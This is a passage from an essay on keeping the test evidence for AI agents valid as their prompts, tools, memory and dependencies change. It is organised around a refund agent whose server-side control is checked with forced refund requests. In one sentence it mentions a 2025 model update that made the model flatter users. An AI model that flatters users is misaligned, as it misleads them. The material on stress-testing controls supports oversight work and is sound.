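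The register has categories for ten kinds of component, including tools, data and memory. A company could require every entry to cover all ten and give a reason for any marked "none". Software could also record which services a test run contacts and compare them with the declared list. Neither method would find every undeclared component, so a few tests should run on a fixed schedule whatever the register shows.

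The size of a change is just as hard to judge. The switch from cents to dollars may be one line of code, and the supplier might well call it a patch. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update, which made the model flatter users, to have only a subtle effect. A team should therefore test the new version before copying the supplier's label into the register.

### Many small changes

The prompt is only a relevant dependency of the server-check evidence, so a patch to it has no effect. Twenty patches in a row also have no effect, even if together they rewrite half the prompt. Srivastava acknowledges that the register doesn't handle this and leaves each organisation to limit how many small changes may accumulate.

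A simple count, such as treating every fifth patch as a minor change, would work but is rather arbitrary. Comparing the current prompt with the tested version in the configuration record, rather than with last week's version, would be better because small edits can eventually add up to a minor or major change. This wouldn't catch small changes to the prompt, a tool and the help pages that are harmless separately but harmful together, so the company still needs to test the whole agent occasionally.

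### The cost of upkeep

Suppose a weekly review takes half an hour, a monthly test of the controls takes four hours and renewing an authorisation takes a day. One agent in T1 needs about 106 hours of work a year, compared with 12.5 hours for one in T4. A company with 50 agents in T1 would need about three full-time employees, not counting any work triggered by changes.

Mirto and colleagues expect the cost of assurance to grow rapidly as organisations connect more agents, tools and people. Automation would help, because software can detect a new version and rerun 60 forced refund requests overnight. It would help less with identifying dependencies, because that takes someone who knows the system.

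If upkeep takes too long, people will probably fill in entries without checking them. Srivastava hypothesizes that teams can complete a record at an acceptable cost and that doing so changes at least one decision or safeguard. Nobody has tested this either, though it is the result a company would most want to see before adopting the register, because a simpler record that people keep up to date is more useful than a thorough one they have abandoned.

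### A complete record of a bad test

A register can have every field filled and every date current even when the test it records was worthless, as with the retailer's January tests, in which the refund tool was disconnected. Srivastava acknowledges this limit, writing that his rules "check a record, not the world".

He proposes that someone review the test method before anyone relies on the results, and that independent testers examine claims linked to the worst harms. His retest also includes legitimate refund requests, which should reveal a disconnected tool because they would fail too.

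He also suggests running the same attempts with the control switched off. In his invented figures, harm follows in 12 of 40 failures without the control and in 1 of 80 with it, so the observed rate falls from 30% to 1.25%, a factor of 24. Comparing the lowest plausible rate without the control (16.6%) with the highest plausible rate with it (6.8%) gives a reduction of only about 59%. The comparison is worth making even when the numbers are too small for a precise estimate, because if forced refunds also fail with the check switched off, the test can't show that the check works.

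Reviewers may also disagree about what the evidence shows. Srivastava proposes testing whether trained reviewers agree on a claim's status more often than they would by chance. This test is weak because two reviewers could pass it and still disagree about many important claims.

### Assurance cases that change with the system

Safety engineers use an *assurance case*, or safety case if it concerns safety, to set out a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. The register has no field for the argument. For the server check, the argument might be that the agent can pay customers only through the gateway, that the gateway requires approval from the authorisation service, and that the service refused all 60 requests. Writing this down makes people ask whether the agent has any other way to pay, such as issuing store credit.

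*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and explains why traditional safety cases don't fit AI well. Engineers normally write them for a design that stays fixed after certification, whereas an AI application may rely on a model that its supplier updates without notice. One response is a *dynamic safety case*, which links claims to live measurements so that a bad reading calls a claim into question. For the refund agent, one completed over-limit refund would immediately count as a bad reading. But the company still needs the forced attempts for periods when nobody requests such a refund.

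*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes that after a change to an autonomous system, software should automatically rerun the low-effort mathematical checks in its assurance case, and people should redo the evidence for complex or important claims. Dividing the register's updates in the same way would reduce its upkeep.

*Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes an earlier method, by Kokaly and colleagues, that also sorts evidence after a change. It marks each part of an assurance case for reuse, rechecking or revision. It finds every affected part but may also flag parts that are fine. This is safer than missing an affected part, although people may start to ignore the flags if there are too many. The method works from a model of the system, so it would presumably miss a dependency that the model leaves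 out, just as the register would miss one that nobody recorded.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests judging the size of a change by whether the updated component still keeps its contract with the rest of the system, which is a better guide than a version number. If it does, a local check may be enough, but if the boundary between components has changed, several claims may fail together. By this standard, the switch from cents to dollars is a major change, even if it takes little code. But the paper says principled rules for updating evidence still have to be developed.

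According to *Accountable partial understanding* (2026), an agent's prompts, tools and generated code may change too quickly for people to keep up with by hand, and AI tools may select or summarise the evidence. A register entry should therefore link to the raw logs of the 60 attempts, not only to a model's summary of them.

A small company with one assistant may not need a register like this. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) requires reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes, and when somebody identifies a risk the company may not have anticipated. These rules are much easier to follow than a register. Their main weakness is that a minor change to a critical component, which the register would catch, could go untested until the next scheduled reassessment.

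### When a tool or the agent's memory changes

Mirto and colleagues find no settled rule for when a change to a tool or to an agent's memory invalidates earlier evidence. Eight of the 14 papers they classify as mainly about evidence over time use assurance cases, so researchers have ways to record the evidence, but they lack a link between seeing a change and having to act on it. Mirto and colleagues argue that an organisation should decide which changes invalidate a claim, which signals give enough warning, and how much to test again. Srivastava's table is one attempt at such a rule, and it works best for components with clear versions.

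Some of the changes that matter happen outside the agent. In a constructed example from Mirto and colleagues, an agent helps technicians set up an industrial motor drive. It reads a copy of the drive's settings saved before a firmware update and recommends a current limit that is no longer safe. The drive has changed since the agent was tested, although the agent and its tools have not. A register would reveal this change only if it listed the drive's firmware as a dependency.

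Memory is harder still because it changes all the time. Suppose the refund agent saves a note after each of 1,000 conversations a day, and each note counts as a patch. The register then requires 1,000 reviews a day if memory is a critical dependency, and none at all if it is only a relevant one, however much the memory grows.

The company could instead rerun its tests every month on a copy of the agent's current memory. It could also restore the tested version of the memory every night so that the old evidence applies again each morning, but the agent would then lose what customers had told it the day before.
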